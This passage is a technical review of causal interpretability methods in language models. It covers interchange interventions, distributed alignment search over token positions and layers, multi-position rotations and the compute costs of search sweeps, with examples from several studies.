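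A less disruptive version is to exchange token 2's vector at an early layer while holding token 4's vector after layer 3 at its base value. If the exchange then has no effect, all its influence passed through the held vector. Any remaining effect must have arrived later or by another route.

### From the subject to the last token

The idea that information moves from a subject to the end of the prompt comes largely from research on factual recall. In 2022, Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject of a factual prompt, then restored single vectors from a clean run to see which ones brought back the correct answer. The strongest effects came from restoring vectors at the last token of the subject in the middle layers and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023)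 blocked attention between positions and concluded that attention heads extract the requested fact from the subject's position. They also found that these heads often encode the link between subject and fact in their own weights, in which case the head transforms the information while moving it.

In the city experiments by Mueller and colleagues, where a variable can be found also depends on the source prompt. The country scored high at the prompt's last token when the sources were questions about a city. The researchers also used Wikipedia sentences that mention a city but contain no question about it. Scores were generally lower with these sources, and the signal was clearest at the last token of the city's name in the middle layers. One likely reason is that moving the country to the end of the prompt is of little use when the prompt doesn't require it. A variable that moves only when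 required will be missing from the last token of such a source, even if the model represents it well at the name.

Their multiple-choice experiments track a variable across two positions using the stricter kind of pair, in which the base and source differ in both the correct option's place in the list and the letters. In Gemma-2 2B, DAS could isolate the correct option's position at the correct letter's token in the middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. DAS could exchange the answer letter at practically every layer, but exchanging the whole vector worked reliably only at the last token in layers near the top.

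The benchmark's summary scores also cover a set of grade-school science questions. These scores average over all three kinds of pair and use the better token position at each layer. The table gives the IIA at the best layer, with the average over layers in brackets.

| Questions and model | Position, whole vector | Position, DAS | Letter, whole vector | Letter, DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, Gemma-2 2B | 77% (44%) | 93% (77%) | 100% (61%) | 97% (95%) |
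| Colour, Llama-3.1 8B | 68% (46%) | 91% (77%) | 100% (77%) | 100% (94%) |
| Science, Gemma-2 2B | 74% (43%) | 88% (76%) | 100% (63%) | 94% (88%) |
| Science, Llama-3.1 8B | 72% (47%) | 84% (74%) | 100% (68%) | 99% (88%) |

For the letter in the colour questions, Gemma's average score across its 26 layers is only 2 points below its score at the best layer. The shortfalls add up to about 50 points, so the score can't drop far for many layers between the two positions. If the letter's information moves from one token to the other, it does so within a few layers.

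The average score for the position variable doesn't show which layers are weak. It is 16 points below the best layer's score, about what it would be if seven layers were at the one-third baseline and the rest at 93%. The weak layers could be in the middle, at the bottom, before the model has worked out which option is correct, or at the top, after it has turned the position into a letter.

The maps show that the position variable has an effect first at the letter's token and, in later layers, at the last token. The strict pairs rule out the possibility that the exchanged subspace simply held the letter. These results don't show that the last token got the position from the letter's token, because DAS learned new directions at every site and the experiments neither transferred directions between sites nor blocked attention.

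### Pointers and the answers they lead to

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, followed information through more positions and tested more of the links between them. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, short stories about two characters. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is asked what one character believes is in one of the containers, and the correct answer is "unknown" if that character didn't see it filled.

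The researchers proposed that the model gives each character, object and drink a marker for whether it came first or second of its kind. The token for each drink also receives the markers of its character and object. When the question arrives, the model finds the drink whose markers match the character and object in the question. This gives it the drink's place in the order, such as "second drink", which it uses to fetch the word "coffee". The researchers call each retrieval a lookback. A lookback needs two copies of the same marker. One copy, the address, is stored beside the information to be fetched, and the other, the pointer, is at the token that will fetch it. Attention connects the two when they match.

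To test whether the vector at the last token, a colon, holds the answer or a pointer to it, they replaced that vector in the base story with the one from a source story. In the base story the correct answer is "coffee", the second drink. The source story reverses the order of the characters and objects and uses new drinks, so its correct answer is "tea", the first drink. If the source vector holds the answer, the model should say "tea". If it holds a pointer to the first drink, the model should look up the first drink in the base story and say "beer", which is not the correct answer to either prompt.

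Both effects appeared, but at different depths. Exchanges in layers 34 to 52 consistently gave "beer", and exchanges after layer 56 gave "tea" in all 80 test pairs. The variable therefore changes into another one while staying at the same position. Less careful pairs would hide this change. If both prompts had the same story and differed only in which character the question was about, the pointer and the answer would predict the same word, and the colon would show a single continuous effect from layer 34 to the last layer.

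Further exchanges located the earlier steps:

| Layers | Tokens | What the vectors hold, according to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and objects in the story | Whether each came first or second |
| 33–38 | Drinks | The drink's own place in the order, with the markers of its character and object |
| 34–52 | Final colon | Which drink is the answer, first or second |
| From 56 | Final colon | The drink itself |

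The test at the drink tokens exchanges order without exchanging words. The source was the same story with its two sentences swapped, and the researchers replaced the vector for each drink with the vector for the same drink in the source. The new vector for "beer", for example, came from a story that mentioned beer second instead of first. In low layers this had little effect, as expected if the vector there encodes mostly the word. In layers 33 to 38 it made the model name the other drink.

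Exchanging whole vectors and exchanging learned subspaces gave the same broad pattern at the colon. The researchers found the subspaces by computing the main directions of variation at each site and learning which of them to exchange, rather than by using DAS. They repeated the whole-vector tests on Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B and found the same sequence of steps. Each test used 80 pairs from a few story templates, so the layer ranges are well supported for these stories but might differ for ordinary prose.

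They also looked at BigToM, an existing set of less uniform stories. At the colon, the pointer was in layers 33 to 51 and the answer appeared after layer 59, similar to the depths in their own stories. But the directions that carried the pointer were very different. The tests suggest that the same model holds the same variable in two different subspaces at the same kind of token. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that the variable has changed, even when the token position is the same and the layers are similar.

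*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) examines what kind of pointer reaches the last token. One base prompt lists what four people love (Ann ale, Joe jam, Pete pie, Tim tea) and asks about Tim. The source prompt rearranges the list (Joe ale, Ann pie, Pete jam, Tim tea) and asks about Ann. If the source's last-token activation replaces the base's, a pointer to the second place in the list would lead to "jam", a pointer based on the name Ann to "ale", and a pointer to the word "pie" to "pie".

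"Pie" is also the source's answer, so that result could mean that the last token already held the finished answer. The researchers ruled this out with sources whose answer doesn't appear in the base, such as "cod". A copied answer would make the model output "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" would match nothing in the base's list. In Gemma-2 2B, an exchange in the last layer before retrieval didn't produce the absent word, but an exchange one layer later did. The later exchange shows that the model doesn't just suppress words missing from the prompt, and the one-layer difference shows how precise a layer search sometimes has to be.

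With 20 pairs in the list, all three kinds of pointer contributed. Place in the list almost entirely determined the output for the first and last pairs, but it accounted for only about 20% of outputs in the middle, where the word-based pointers mattered more. The researchers compared the model's probabilities after the exchange with those predicted by different causal models, on a scale from 0 to 1. A causal model using only place in the list scored 0.44, below the 0.50 of a uniform guess, while a weighted mixture of all three pointers scored 0.95. IIA for "place in the list" could therefore be low at the last token even if the sweep had found the right site, because that variable may be only part of what passes through it. Mueller and colleagues' lists have just four options, so their results may not hold for long lists.

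### Layers where neither end responds

The toy network with two readers has layers in which exchanges at each position work only half the time. Prakash and colleagues found a more extreme case. Some of their stories state whether one character can observe the other. In the base story, Bob can't see what Carla does, so when asked what Bob believes the cup contains, the right answer is "unknown". In the source story, Bob can see what she does, so the right answer is the drink.

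In layers 10 to 23, exchanging the vectors of the sentences about who can see whom changed the answer. After layer 31, exchanging the vectors of the question and answer tokens changed it. Neither exchange worked alone between layers 24 and 31, but exchanging both groups of tokens together changed the answer at every layer from 10 onward.

They explain the gap as a mismatch. By layer 24, the visibility sentences hold an address and the later tokens hold a pointer to it. Changing only one of them leaves a pointer that matches no address, so the model retrieves nothing. The joint exchange is good evidence that the output depends on both groups of tokens in these layers, but it doesn't establish that a mismatch is the reason. The same result could occur if some heads had already read the sentences, others had not, and half the signal were too weak to change the answer. A graded score could help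 distinguish these explanations. If the reading is split between heads in this way, each exchange alone should move the probabilities part of the way towards the source's answer, whereas a completely failed lookup should leave them near "unknown".

The pattern was similar in BigToM. Exchanges at the visibility sentence worked up to layer 17, exchanges at the question worked after layer 26, and exchanges at both worked throughout. Testing only one position at a time would have left an unexplained gap in both sets of stories.

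A site can also score low in an ordinary sweep because two effects of the variable cancel out, as the study found with the order markers of the characters and objects. These markers feed both the addresses at the drink tokens and the pointers from the question. Exchanging the vectors of the names changes both copies in the same way, so they still match and the model names the same drink. When the researchers held the drink tokens at their base values and repeated the exchange, the addresses stayed fixed while the pointers changed, and the model named the other drink. This located the markers in layers 20 to 34.

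Blocking attention gave less definite results. The researchers used Geva and colleagues' technique to find out what the second visibility sentence collects from earlier text. They blocked its attention to the sentence about the observed character's action, to the first visibility sentence, or to both, then allowed it again one layer at a time. Every cut lowered IIA. Up to about layer 15, IIA may have dropped only because the sentence couldn't collect the order markers of the characters it names. IIA stayed low in later layers too, so the researchers suggest that the sentence also retrieves the observed character's marker for later use. They present this as speculation, and their stories have too few characters to settle it.

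### Chains of copies and parallel routes

A small network trained from scratch makes it possible to follow one value over several steps. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on 17-line programs such as

b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:

with other assignments mixed in as distractors. The last line asks for the value of z, here 8. After training, the network answered more than 99.9% of unseen programs correctly.

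The source was the same program with a different starting number, and an exchange succeeded if the network output the new number. In this example, the sites that worked followed the chain from "8" to the "b" in the second line, the "q" in the third, the queried "z" and finally the colon. Exchanging individual heads' outputs showed which heads moved the number. Two heads in layers 6 and 7 carried the number through the first step, three in layers 7 to 9 did most of the next two steps, and three in layer 11 brought it to the colon.

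One of these heads, in layer 8, took part in both the second and the third step. A head reads and writes through the same matrices wherever it acts, so this suggests that the number has a similar form at successive tokens and that the network is copying it. The researchers also exchanged a subspace of 10 directions at the tokens on the right-hand side of the assignments, at the input to layer 6. This changed the output as predicted in 92% of cases, so those vectors carry the number in a compact form. The researchers don't report using the same directions for every step, which would have tested copying more directly.

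The route also depended on the program. If the starting number was on the first line, the network usually moved it straight to the colon in layer 1 and skipped the chain. This shortcut remained from early in training. One-step programs with the number on the first line seemed to use both routes. Averaging over all programs would have produced a heat map with two moderately warm paths, although most programs mainly used one.

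For chains of four steps, the signal disappeared after the second token in the chain. The network still answered correctly, so the number must have reached the colon. The averaged results cover only the tokens in the chain, the queried variable and the colon, so the number may have passed through another token. It may also have been at several tokens at once, so that no single exchange could change the answer.

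A study of pronouns suggests that large models can have parallel routes too. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used sentences in which a technician goes by "they", a customer goes by "she", and the model must choose a pronoun for the technician. The model could use the pronoun given for the technician, the most recent pronoun, or the one stereotypically associated with the job. The researchers trained Boundless DAS for each of these at every second layer and found subspaces for all three. They don't report searching over token positions, so their best layers give little evidence of where the information was before it reached the answer. The order of the layers is also uncertain for one model, OLMo-2-7B, because the text puts the three variables at layers 8, 6 and 0, while the results table puts them at 14, 16 and 14.

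Their experiments on attention heads are more informative about movement. They looked for heads that bring the technician's own pronoun to the last token, then switched those heads off there. In OLMo-2-1B, removing 11 of them reduced accuracy from 0.94 to 0.16, while removing 11 random heads reduced it by only 0.07. Removing 72 of the heads that repeat the most recent pronoun reduced accuracy from 0.80 to 0.44 in the same model, but removing 72 random heads reduced it by 0.22. With 50 test sentences per condition, the evidence is strong that a few heads move the technician's pronoun in this model, and much weaker that a larger set moves the most recent one. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the 11 heads found for the technician's pronoun reduced accuracy by only 0.04, the same as removing random heads, so not all the models move this pronoun through a few heads.

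## Variables spread over several positions

In some layers, Prakash and colleagues could change a model's answer about a character's belief only by exchanging two groups of tokens together. A sweep that exchanges one position at a time can miss such a variable, even with the best subspace at each site, because the network may keep several copies of the variable or encode it only in the combination of several positions.

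### Redundant copies

Suppose tokens 2 and 3 each hold a copy of the same bit, 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". The last token reads both, and the network outputs "on" if the copies add up to more than 1.5. Let the base be "off" and the source "on". Exchanging either token alone gives a sum of 1, so the output stays "off". Exchanging both gives 2, so the output changes to "on".

A single exchange is enough in the other direction, from "on" to "off", because it lowers the total to 1. If both kinds of pair are equally common, each site scores 50%. If the base is always "off", both sites score 0% and the variable seems to be missing.

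A different rule for reading the copies wouldn't solve the problem. Exchanging token 2 in an "off" prompt leaves the network with a 1 at token 2 and a 0 at token 3. Exchanging token 3 in an "on" prompt leaves it in the same state. The output should be "on" after the first exchange and "off" after the second, so one of them must fail. If only two positions carry the bit, and pairs from "off" to "on" are as common as pairs from "on" to "off", the two positions' scores on these pairs therefore add up to 100%. With three copies and a majority vote, every exchange of a single position fails, and the heat map shows low scores at that layer even though three positions carry the bit.

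Stanford NLP's *An Exploration on Voting Mechanisms*, a tutorial that follows up the Alpaca experiments, notes that Boundless DAS found several good sites for one variable and asks which site determines the output if they hold different values. Good sites in different layers may be stages along the same path. Two good sites in the same layer are harder to explain, but raw IIA can make them look better than they are. If half the pairs call for no change in the output, a site that succeeds on half of the others still gets a raw IIA of 0.75. A direct test would give the two sites values from different sources and check which value the output follows.

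### A value in neither position

Suppose token 2 holds a number x and token 3 holds a number y, both along the same direction u. The network outputs x + y and x − y, and the causal model has one variable for the sum and one for the difference.

Let the base numbers be 5 and 3, with sum 8 and difference 2. Let the source numbers be 6 and 6, with sum 12 and difference 0. Exchanging only the sum should produce a sum of 12 and a difference of 2, which requires x = 7 and y = 5. Copying from the source can't produce these numbers, because it gives 6 and 3 if we exchange token 2, 5 and 6 if we exchange token 3, and 6 and 6 if we exchange both.

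Learning a separate subspace at each token doesn't help, because an exchange at token 2 can raise x from 5 to 6 at most. The sum has its own direction only in the combined space of both vectors.

### Three designs

A multi-position intervention changes activations at two or more token positions at once. Suppose there are m positions in one layer, and let H be their vectors joined end to end. If each vector has d entries, H has md entries, and the exchange has the same form as before:

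H ← H_base + RᵀR(H_source − H_base)

R now has k orthonormal rows of length md. Researchers can restrict R in different ways. For two positions, the main designs are:

- **Shared rotation:** R = [S 0; 0 S], where the semicolon separates the upper rows from the lower ones. The same directions, the rows of S, apply at both positions.
- **Separate rotations:** R = [S₁ 0; 0 S₂]. Each position has its own directions.
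- **Joint rotation:** R = [A B], with no blocks of zeros. One direction can include parts of both vectors.

With the zeros in place, the change at each position depends only on that position's own vectors, so only a joint rotation can exchange the sum and keep the difference. One example has k = 1 and R = [u u]/√2. Along u, the source exceeds the base by 1 at token 2 and by 3 at token 3. Multiplying the source minus the base by R gives 4/√2, and multiplying back by Rᵀ adds 2 at each token, giving 7 and 5, as required.

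All three designs can exchange the redundant bit if both copies lie along the same direction, u. If an attention head has written the second copy along a different direction, v, a shared rotation has to include both u and v. It then exchanges both directions at both tokens, which may also move unrelated information. Using a separate rotation for each token avoids this, because each rotation only has to include the direction that holds the copy at its token.

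The table gives the number of matrix entries for d = 4096 and four positions. The last two columns are for a smaller version that learns only the rows it exchanges, with 16 rows in each matrix.

| Design | Full square rotation | Entries | Entries with 16 rows | Dimensions exchanged with 16 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | d² | about 17 million | 65,536 | 64 (16 at each position) |
| Separate | 4d² | about 67 million | 262,144 | 64 (16 at each position) |
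| Joint | (4d)² | about 268 million | 262,144 | 16 in total |

The size of a full joint rotation matrix grows with the square of the number of positions, which is why Geiger and colleagues looked at only one of BERT's tokens in 2023. If the matrix has a fixed number of rows, its size grows only in proportion to the number of positions and is a much smaller obstacle. A joint rotation still requires every prompt to have the same number of positions, whereas a shared rotation works with any number, as long as the base and source prompts have the same number.

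### Several positions in pyvene and ReFT

The open-source library *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) lets users choose several token positions and change them all in one run of the model, with vectors taken from different inputs. One example runs GPT-2 on the prompt "The capital of Spain is" and inserts two vectors at layer 3. The vector for "language" comes from a prompt about the language of Spain, and the vector for "Italy" comes from a prompt about the capital of Italy. In the output shown in the tutorial *Introduction to pyvene* (Wu, 2024), "Italian" becomes the fourth most likely next token, with a probability of 3.4%. This demonstration uses only one prompt, but the same set-up could give two copies of a variable conflicting values.

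The library covers all three designs. Separate interventions learn separate directions by default, but they share weights when linked. Wu also describes a setting that applies one intervention at several positions, which has the same effect as linking. For the joint design, Stanford NLP's *pyvene.models.modeling_utils* lists a function that turns the vectors of several positions into one long vector.

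Representation finetuning (ReFT) uses similar interventions to adapt a model to a task without changing its weights. *ReFT* (2024) defines an intervention by three things: a function Φ, a set of positions P and a layer l. In its main version, the function is

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

This is the DAS exchange with the source's coordinates, Rh_source, replaced by a learned target, Wh + b. No source prompt is needed.

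The method intervenes on a fixed number of tokens at the start of the prompt and a fixed number at the end, so the added computation doesn't grow with prompt length. The researchers tune both numbers, the set of layers, and whether positions in the same layer share parameters ("tied") or have their own ("untied"). Since Φ takes one position's vector and returns one vector, neither version can learn a direction that mixes positions.

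ReFT chooses which positions to edit only to improve the model's performance on the task, so it doesn't matter whether the model normally keeps the relevant information there. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) makes the related point that an effective intervention at one location isn't sufficient evidence that the information is located there, because interventions elsewhere may work just as well.

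### Pooling a span into one vector

A phrase may have two tokens in the base and four in the source, so joining its token vectors end to end gives vectors of different lengths. Pooling avoids this by combining a span's token vectors into one vector the size of a single token's. Boguraev and colleagues needed a similar method for their multilingual study because the same part of a sentence takes up different numbers of tokens in different languages.

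The study tested subject-verb agreement, pronoun gender, and filler-gap sentences such as "I know what she saw", though not every language has all three constructions. It used four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. At each layer and template position, the researchers trained one direction in one language and tested it in the others on 100 held-out pairs. The directions transferred significantly better to the same construction in other languages than to the controls, which were unrelated constructions and arbitrary output words. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar.

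Suppose Boguraev and colleagues pool a span by averaging its vectors, then add the resulting change to every token in it. With a single direction a and m tokens, this is exactly a joint rotation with

R = [a a … a]/√m

Searching for a direction a in the average activation over a span requires learning only d numbers, however long the span is. But this method can't detect a variable that raises one token's value along a and lowers another's by the same amount, because the average stays the same.

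Averaging can also weaken the exchange. In the English agreement sentences, one template position covers the whole of "The man" or "The men". At the embedding layer, "The" is the same in both, so only the noun differs, and averaging over the two tokens gives it half the required change. In Italian, "L'uomo" and "Gli uomini" differ in both the article and the noun, so averaging loses less of the signal. The same mechanism could therefore score differently in two languages just because of how they mark number or split into tokens. The study's regression on grammatical similarity partly guards against this by including a separate adjustment for each language in which the directions were tested.

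Merged words cause the opposite problem, because two template positions share one vector. The French "qu'il" covers both the filler and the subject, so high scores in both columns would show that two directions work at one site, not that the information is at two sites or has moved from one to the other.

### Searching every token at once

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) searched all token positions together, so they didn't have to choose among them. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with 768-dimensional vectors, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. The prompt "X+Y+Z=" has six tokens, so joining the residual stream vectors from every position at one layer gives a vector with 4,608 entries. They used DAS to search this space for subspaces of dimension k = 64, 128 or 256.

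They compared seven causal models, each with one intermediate variable. This could be a single number, the sum of two numbers or the sum of all three. For example, let the base be 1+2+3 and the source 10+4+8:

| Variable exchanged | Calculation | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 + 2 + 3 | 15 |
| Y | 1 + 4 + 3 | 8 |
| Z | 1 + 2 + 8 | 11 |
| X+Y | (10 + 4) + 3 | 17 |
| X+Z | (10 + 8) + 2 | 20 |
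| Y+Z | 1 + (4 + 8) | 13 |
| X+Y+Z | 10 + 4 + 8 | 22 |

The results were stable across the three values of k. Up to layer 4, the researchers could exchange each of the three numbers separately. At layer 11, they could exchange only the sum of all three. Between these layers, the models with a single number or a partial sum only partly fitted. Among the partial sums, X+Y scored highest. Pîslar and colleagues think this is probably because attention runs from earlier tokens to later ones, so the model can use X, but not Z, when it processes Y.

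The model with X+Y+Z had an IIA of 100% at every layer. The researchers call it the trivial model, because its only variable is the answer. Replacing the whole residual stream at any layer with the source's necessarily makes the network give the source's answer. A subspace with 256 of the 4,608 dimensions can still hold everything that differs between two prompts. At the embedding layer, each number has ten possible vectors, and the differences between ten vectors span at most nine dimensions. Three numbers therefore need at most 27 dimensions, fewer than the smallest k in the main results.

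A high score for X+Y in a low layer would also be weak evidence that the network had added anything. If the intervention replaces the embeddings of X and Y, the network receives the prompt 10+4+3. Any network that can add will answer 17, whether or not it adds X and Y first. For any variable, an intervention that can replace all the input tokens the variable depends on can succeed just by editing the prompt.

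The single numbers stop being exchangeable in later layers, which is the more informative result and good evidence that the model has combined them by layer 11. It doesn't show at which token the model combines them, because every subspace could use all six tokens.

The search had even more freedom in the same researchers' logic task, which used 15-token prompts. The task has only 64 possible inputs, so at any layer the differences between the network's states span at most 63 dimensions. A single subspace with k = 256 can contain them all. The scores of the 13 causal models began to differ only at layer 10, so the scores in earlier layers provide little evidence about which model is right.

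Pîslar and colleagues suggest that partial scores arise because the network is at different stages of the computation for different inputs. They therefore assign some inputs to one causal model and some to another. In the logic task at layer 10, one such combination covered 75% of the inputs with no failed exchanges, while each of its models alone covered 50% or less. This fits their explanation, but the procedure chooses inputs based on which exchanges succeeded, so combining models would probably increase coverage somewhat even if the explanation were wrong.

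The more positions an intervention includes, the closer it can come to replacing the whole input, and the weaker the evidence a success gives about where the variable is located. A longer vector also gives DAS more directions to exploit. Geiger and colleagues tested this on untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS couldn't raise IIA when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input.

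### Leaving out one position at a time

After finding a multi-position intervention that works, a researcher can leave out each position in turn and measure how much IIA falls. One way is to keep the trained directions but restore one position to its base vector. With separate interventions, pyvene can do this by skipping one of them. With a joint rotation, the researcher computes the exchange as usual and then undoes the change at that position.

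The other way to test a position is to retrain the subspace without it. If restoring the position lowers the score but retraining without it doesn't, the original subspace used that position but the intervention doesn't need it. A drop after restoring a position is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the variable must be there. Restoring one position can also create a mismatch, as with the pointers and addresses in the belief stories, where changing only one of the two made the lookup fail.

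The table shows the results of exchanging whole vectors in a three-token network. The two inputs in each pair differ in the bit, and the base is "on" in half of the pairs.

| Where the bit is | Exchange all three | Leave one out | Exchange only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at token 2 | 100% | 0% without token 2, otherwise 100% | 100% for token 2, otherwise 0% |
| At tokens 2 and 3, with "on" only if both copies are on | 100% | 50% without token 2 or 3, otherwise 100% | 50% for token 2 or 3, otherwise 0% |
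| At all three tokens, with a majority vote | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The test's main weakness shows up in the majority vote, where leaving out any one token makes no difference. Each token therefore looks unnecessary, although together they hold the whole variable. Finding these copies requires leaving out two tokens at once. The number of possible subsets doubles with every added position, so checking them all soon becomes impractical.

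For each token, the scores in the last two columns add up to 100%. Exchanging everything except token 2 leaves the network in the same state as exchanging only token 2 with the base and source reversed. So when there are only two possible answers and the full intervention exchanges whole vectors at every position, leaving one position out adds no information to a single-position sweep. Leaving one out is more useful for learned subspaces, or when the intervention covers only some of the positions.

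Wu and colleagues looked for where Pythia-6.9B represents the gender of a name in sentences such as "Sarah walked because she". A linear probe could read the gender at almost every combination of layer and position, while one-dimensional DAS worked at far fewer. They took this as evidence that probes can succeed where the information has no causal role. However, some of the positions where DAS failed may hold redundant copies of the information. Exchanging those positions together would help show whether they have a combined effect.

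### Comparing with whole vectors

Another test is to exchange the full vectors at the same positions and compare the result with exchanging only the learned subspace. If both exchanges produce the predicted output, these positions together are enough to change the output, but learning a subspace has added little. If exchanging the full vectors produces the source's answer while exchanging the subspace produces a different, correctly predicted answer, the subspace has separated the variable from other information at those positions.

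This comparison needs pairs for which the two predictions differ. In the addition example, exchanging all six full vectors gives 22, while exchanging X+Y should give 17. They agree only when Z is the same in both prompts, which happens in 10% of pairs if Z is random. An IIA well above 10% for X+Y would show that the subspace does more than replace the whole state. For X+Y+Z, the two predictions are always the same (22 in this example), so the comparison can't show any benefit from the learned subspace.

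A researcher can also exchange the full vectors at only a few chosen tokens. In the addition task, exchanging only the vectors at X and Y should give 17 in the lowest layers, but not in layers where enough information from X and Y has already moved to later tokens. If exchanging the six-token subspace still gives 17 in those layers, the result must depend on at least one other token. Retraining the subspace without Z, the equals sign or one of the plus signs would help narrow down which.

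## What searching every location costs, and how coarse searches reduce it

A grid sweep trains a new subspace for every combination of settings, so its cost is a product:

cost of a sweep = variables × layers × positions × values of k × seeds × cost of one training run

Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, ran a large sweep on four tasks from the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. Their method takes its training targets from the network's own answers instead of computing them with a causal model, but like DAS it trains one subspace per site. They covered every layer, with one value of k and one seed per site. Multiplying the factors for each task gives their total of 1,188 runs:

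| Task | Layers, summed over the models tested | Positions | Variables | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions | 26 + 32 + 24 = 82 | 3 | 2 | 492 |
| Science questions | 26 + 32 = 58 | 2 | 2 | 232 |
| Two-digit addition | 58 | 2 | 1 | 116 |
| Facts about cities | 58 | 2 | 3 | 348 |

The project took about 200 GPU-hours, including preliminary experiments. With ten values of k and three seeds, the same grid would need 35,640 runs.

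Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, tested fewer locations but more subspace sizes. They trained DAS in Gemma-2 2B on the colour questions, for two variables at the last prompt token in all 26 layers, with ten subspace sizes k between 16 and 1,152. The 520 runs took about 510 minutes on A40 GPUs, or 59 seconds per run.

The compute needed for one run varies a lot. Chang and colleagues trained on 200 pairs for at most 100 passes. For the larger Alpaca model, *Interpretability at Scale* used 20,000 pairs for three passes, which took about 1.5 hours on an A100 GPU.

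### What learning k saves

Boundless DAS removes the number of k values from the product. Without it, an exhaustive search would need a separate run for every k from 1 to the size of the vector. For Alpaca's 4,096-dimensional vectors, at 1.5 hours per run, that would take 256 days for one variable at one site. In practice, researchers using ordinary DAS try a few values and risk missing the best one.

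For each causal model and token position, the Alpaca sweep needed 7 layers × 3 seeds = 21 runs, or about 32 GPU-hours. Covering all 32 layers would have taken 144 GPU-hours. All the experiments together took roughly two weeks on 16 GPUs.

Learning k also makes it harder to search several positions jointly, because the method trains a full square rotation matrix. For ten Alpaca vectors joined end to end, the matrix would have about 1.7 billion entries, which the researchers say is too many to train on a single A100.

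### From one position to every subset

If a variable may be spread over several positions, the number of candidates grows much faster, because each position can be in or out of the intervention. T positions have 2^T − 1 non-empty subsets, so ten positions have 1,023.

The table applies this to the search in Gemma-2 2B. Only the first row is measured, and the rest are extrapolated from it, assuming that every run takes equally long.

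| Search, with 26 layers, two variables and ten values of k | Training runs | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 520 | 8.5 hours |
| Ten positions, one at a time | 5,200 | 85 hours |
| Ten positions, singly and in pairs | 28,600 | 19 days |
| All 1,023 subsets of ten positions | 531,960 | about a year |

The same calculation gives about a billion years for all subsets of a 40-token prompt. The figures for subset searches are probably too low, because a joint rotation over several positions has more entries to train. They also cover only subsets within one layer.

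The runs are independent, so using more GPUs shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. A researcher can reduce it by postponing some choices. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* searched for the carry at eight sites with one seed each, then compared three seeds only at the best site. This takes about 10 runs instead of 24, but one unlucky seed can rule out a good site. Sun and colleagues avoid the sweep over positions by training a second network to choose them, though training that network also takes computation.

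### Screening with whole vectors

A coarse-to-fine search runs a cheap test at every site and trains subspaces only where that test finds something. The usual test is full-vector patching. It has nothing to train, so it needs no seeds and no choice of k. After recording the source's activations, the researcher needs one forward pass per pair and site. The cost becomes

cost = screening + variables × sites kept × values of k × seeds × cost of one training run

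Screening all 1,280 cells of a 40-token prompt in a 32-layer model, with 100 pairs per cell, takes 128,000 forward passes. One training run in the Alpaca experiments used 60,000 forward passes and as many backward passes. Screening the whole grid therefore takes about as much compute as one or two training runs.

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a language model compares numbers, follows this pattern. The researchers first restored the full residual stream at every layer and every token from the first number of interest to the end of the prompt. They then patched layers 18 to 22 at the last token, and their recovery score rose most at layer 20, from 0.09 to 0.55. They compared the full vector with its two main directions of variation only at that layer.

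For very large numbers of sites, even one forward pass per site takes a lot of compute. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the difference between the source and base vectors by the gradient of the output, so a few passes per pair cover the whole grid. The estimate assumes that the output changes in proportion to the vector. Mueller and colleagues note that the estimate can be inaccurate and that averaging gradients over several intermediate steps improves it. Attribution patching is safest for shortlisting sites to test with exact patching.

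How much a screen saves depends on how strict it is. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared full-vector patching with DAS on 78 tasks in six small models. They tested 18,221 cells, excluding those that the difference between the two inputs could not reach. Full-vector patching had a significant effect in the expected direction at about 13,600 of them. Training DAS at only those cells would have saved only about a quarter of the runs. Saving more requires keeping only the strongest sites, which increases the risk of dropping a good one.

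### When the screen misses a site

Full-vector patching can fail at a site that holds the variable if the same vector also holds another variable. Suppose the researcher is looking for the position of the correct option, and the base is the salmon question from the first section, with answer D. The table compares a site that holds both the position and the answer letter with a site that holds neither.

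| Source differs in | Prediction if only the position changes | Output if the site holds both | Output if the site holds neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | C | C | D |
| Letters | D | L | D |
| Both | C | F | D |

Both sites score only the one-third baseline, so a screen based on IIA can't distinguish them, although DAS might separate the position from the letter at the first site and could find nothing at the second.

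The same problem affects the questions about cities. In half of these pairs, the question is about a different attribute from the one exchanged, so the answer should stay the same. For the continent in Gemma-2 2B, exchanging whole vectors gave an average IIA of 48% across layers. Muratore and Mathis measured 61% for a random subspace, which mostly leaves the answer unchanged, while DAS reached 75%. Ranking sites by whole-vector IIA would penalise those where the exchange has the strongest effect.

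Screening by how much the output changes, or using pairs that differ only in the variable of interest, is safer. Both approaches let through some sites that hold a different variable. This is acceptable because testing an extra site takes a few training runs, whereas the search never revisits a site dropped by mistake.

Measuring how much the output changes doesn't reveal a site if two effects there cancel. Suppose a vector holds x and y, and the network outputs x − y. With a base of (5, 3) and a source of (7, 5), exchanging the whole vector leaves the output at 2, while exchanging only x changes it to 4. A base and source that differ only in x would reveal the site.

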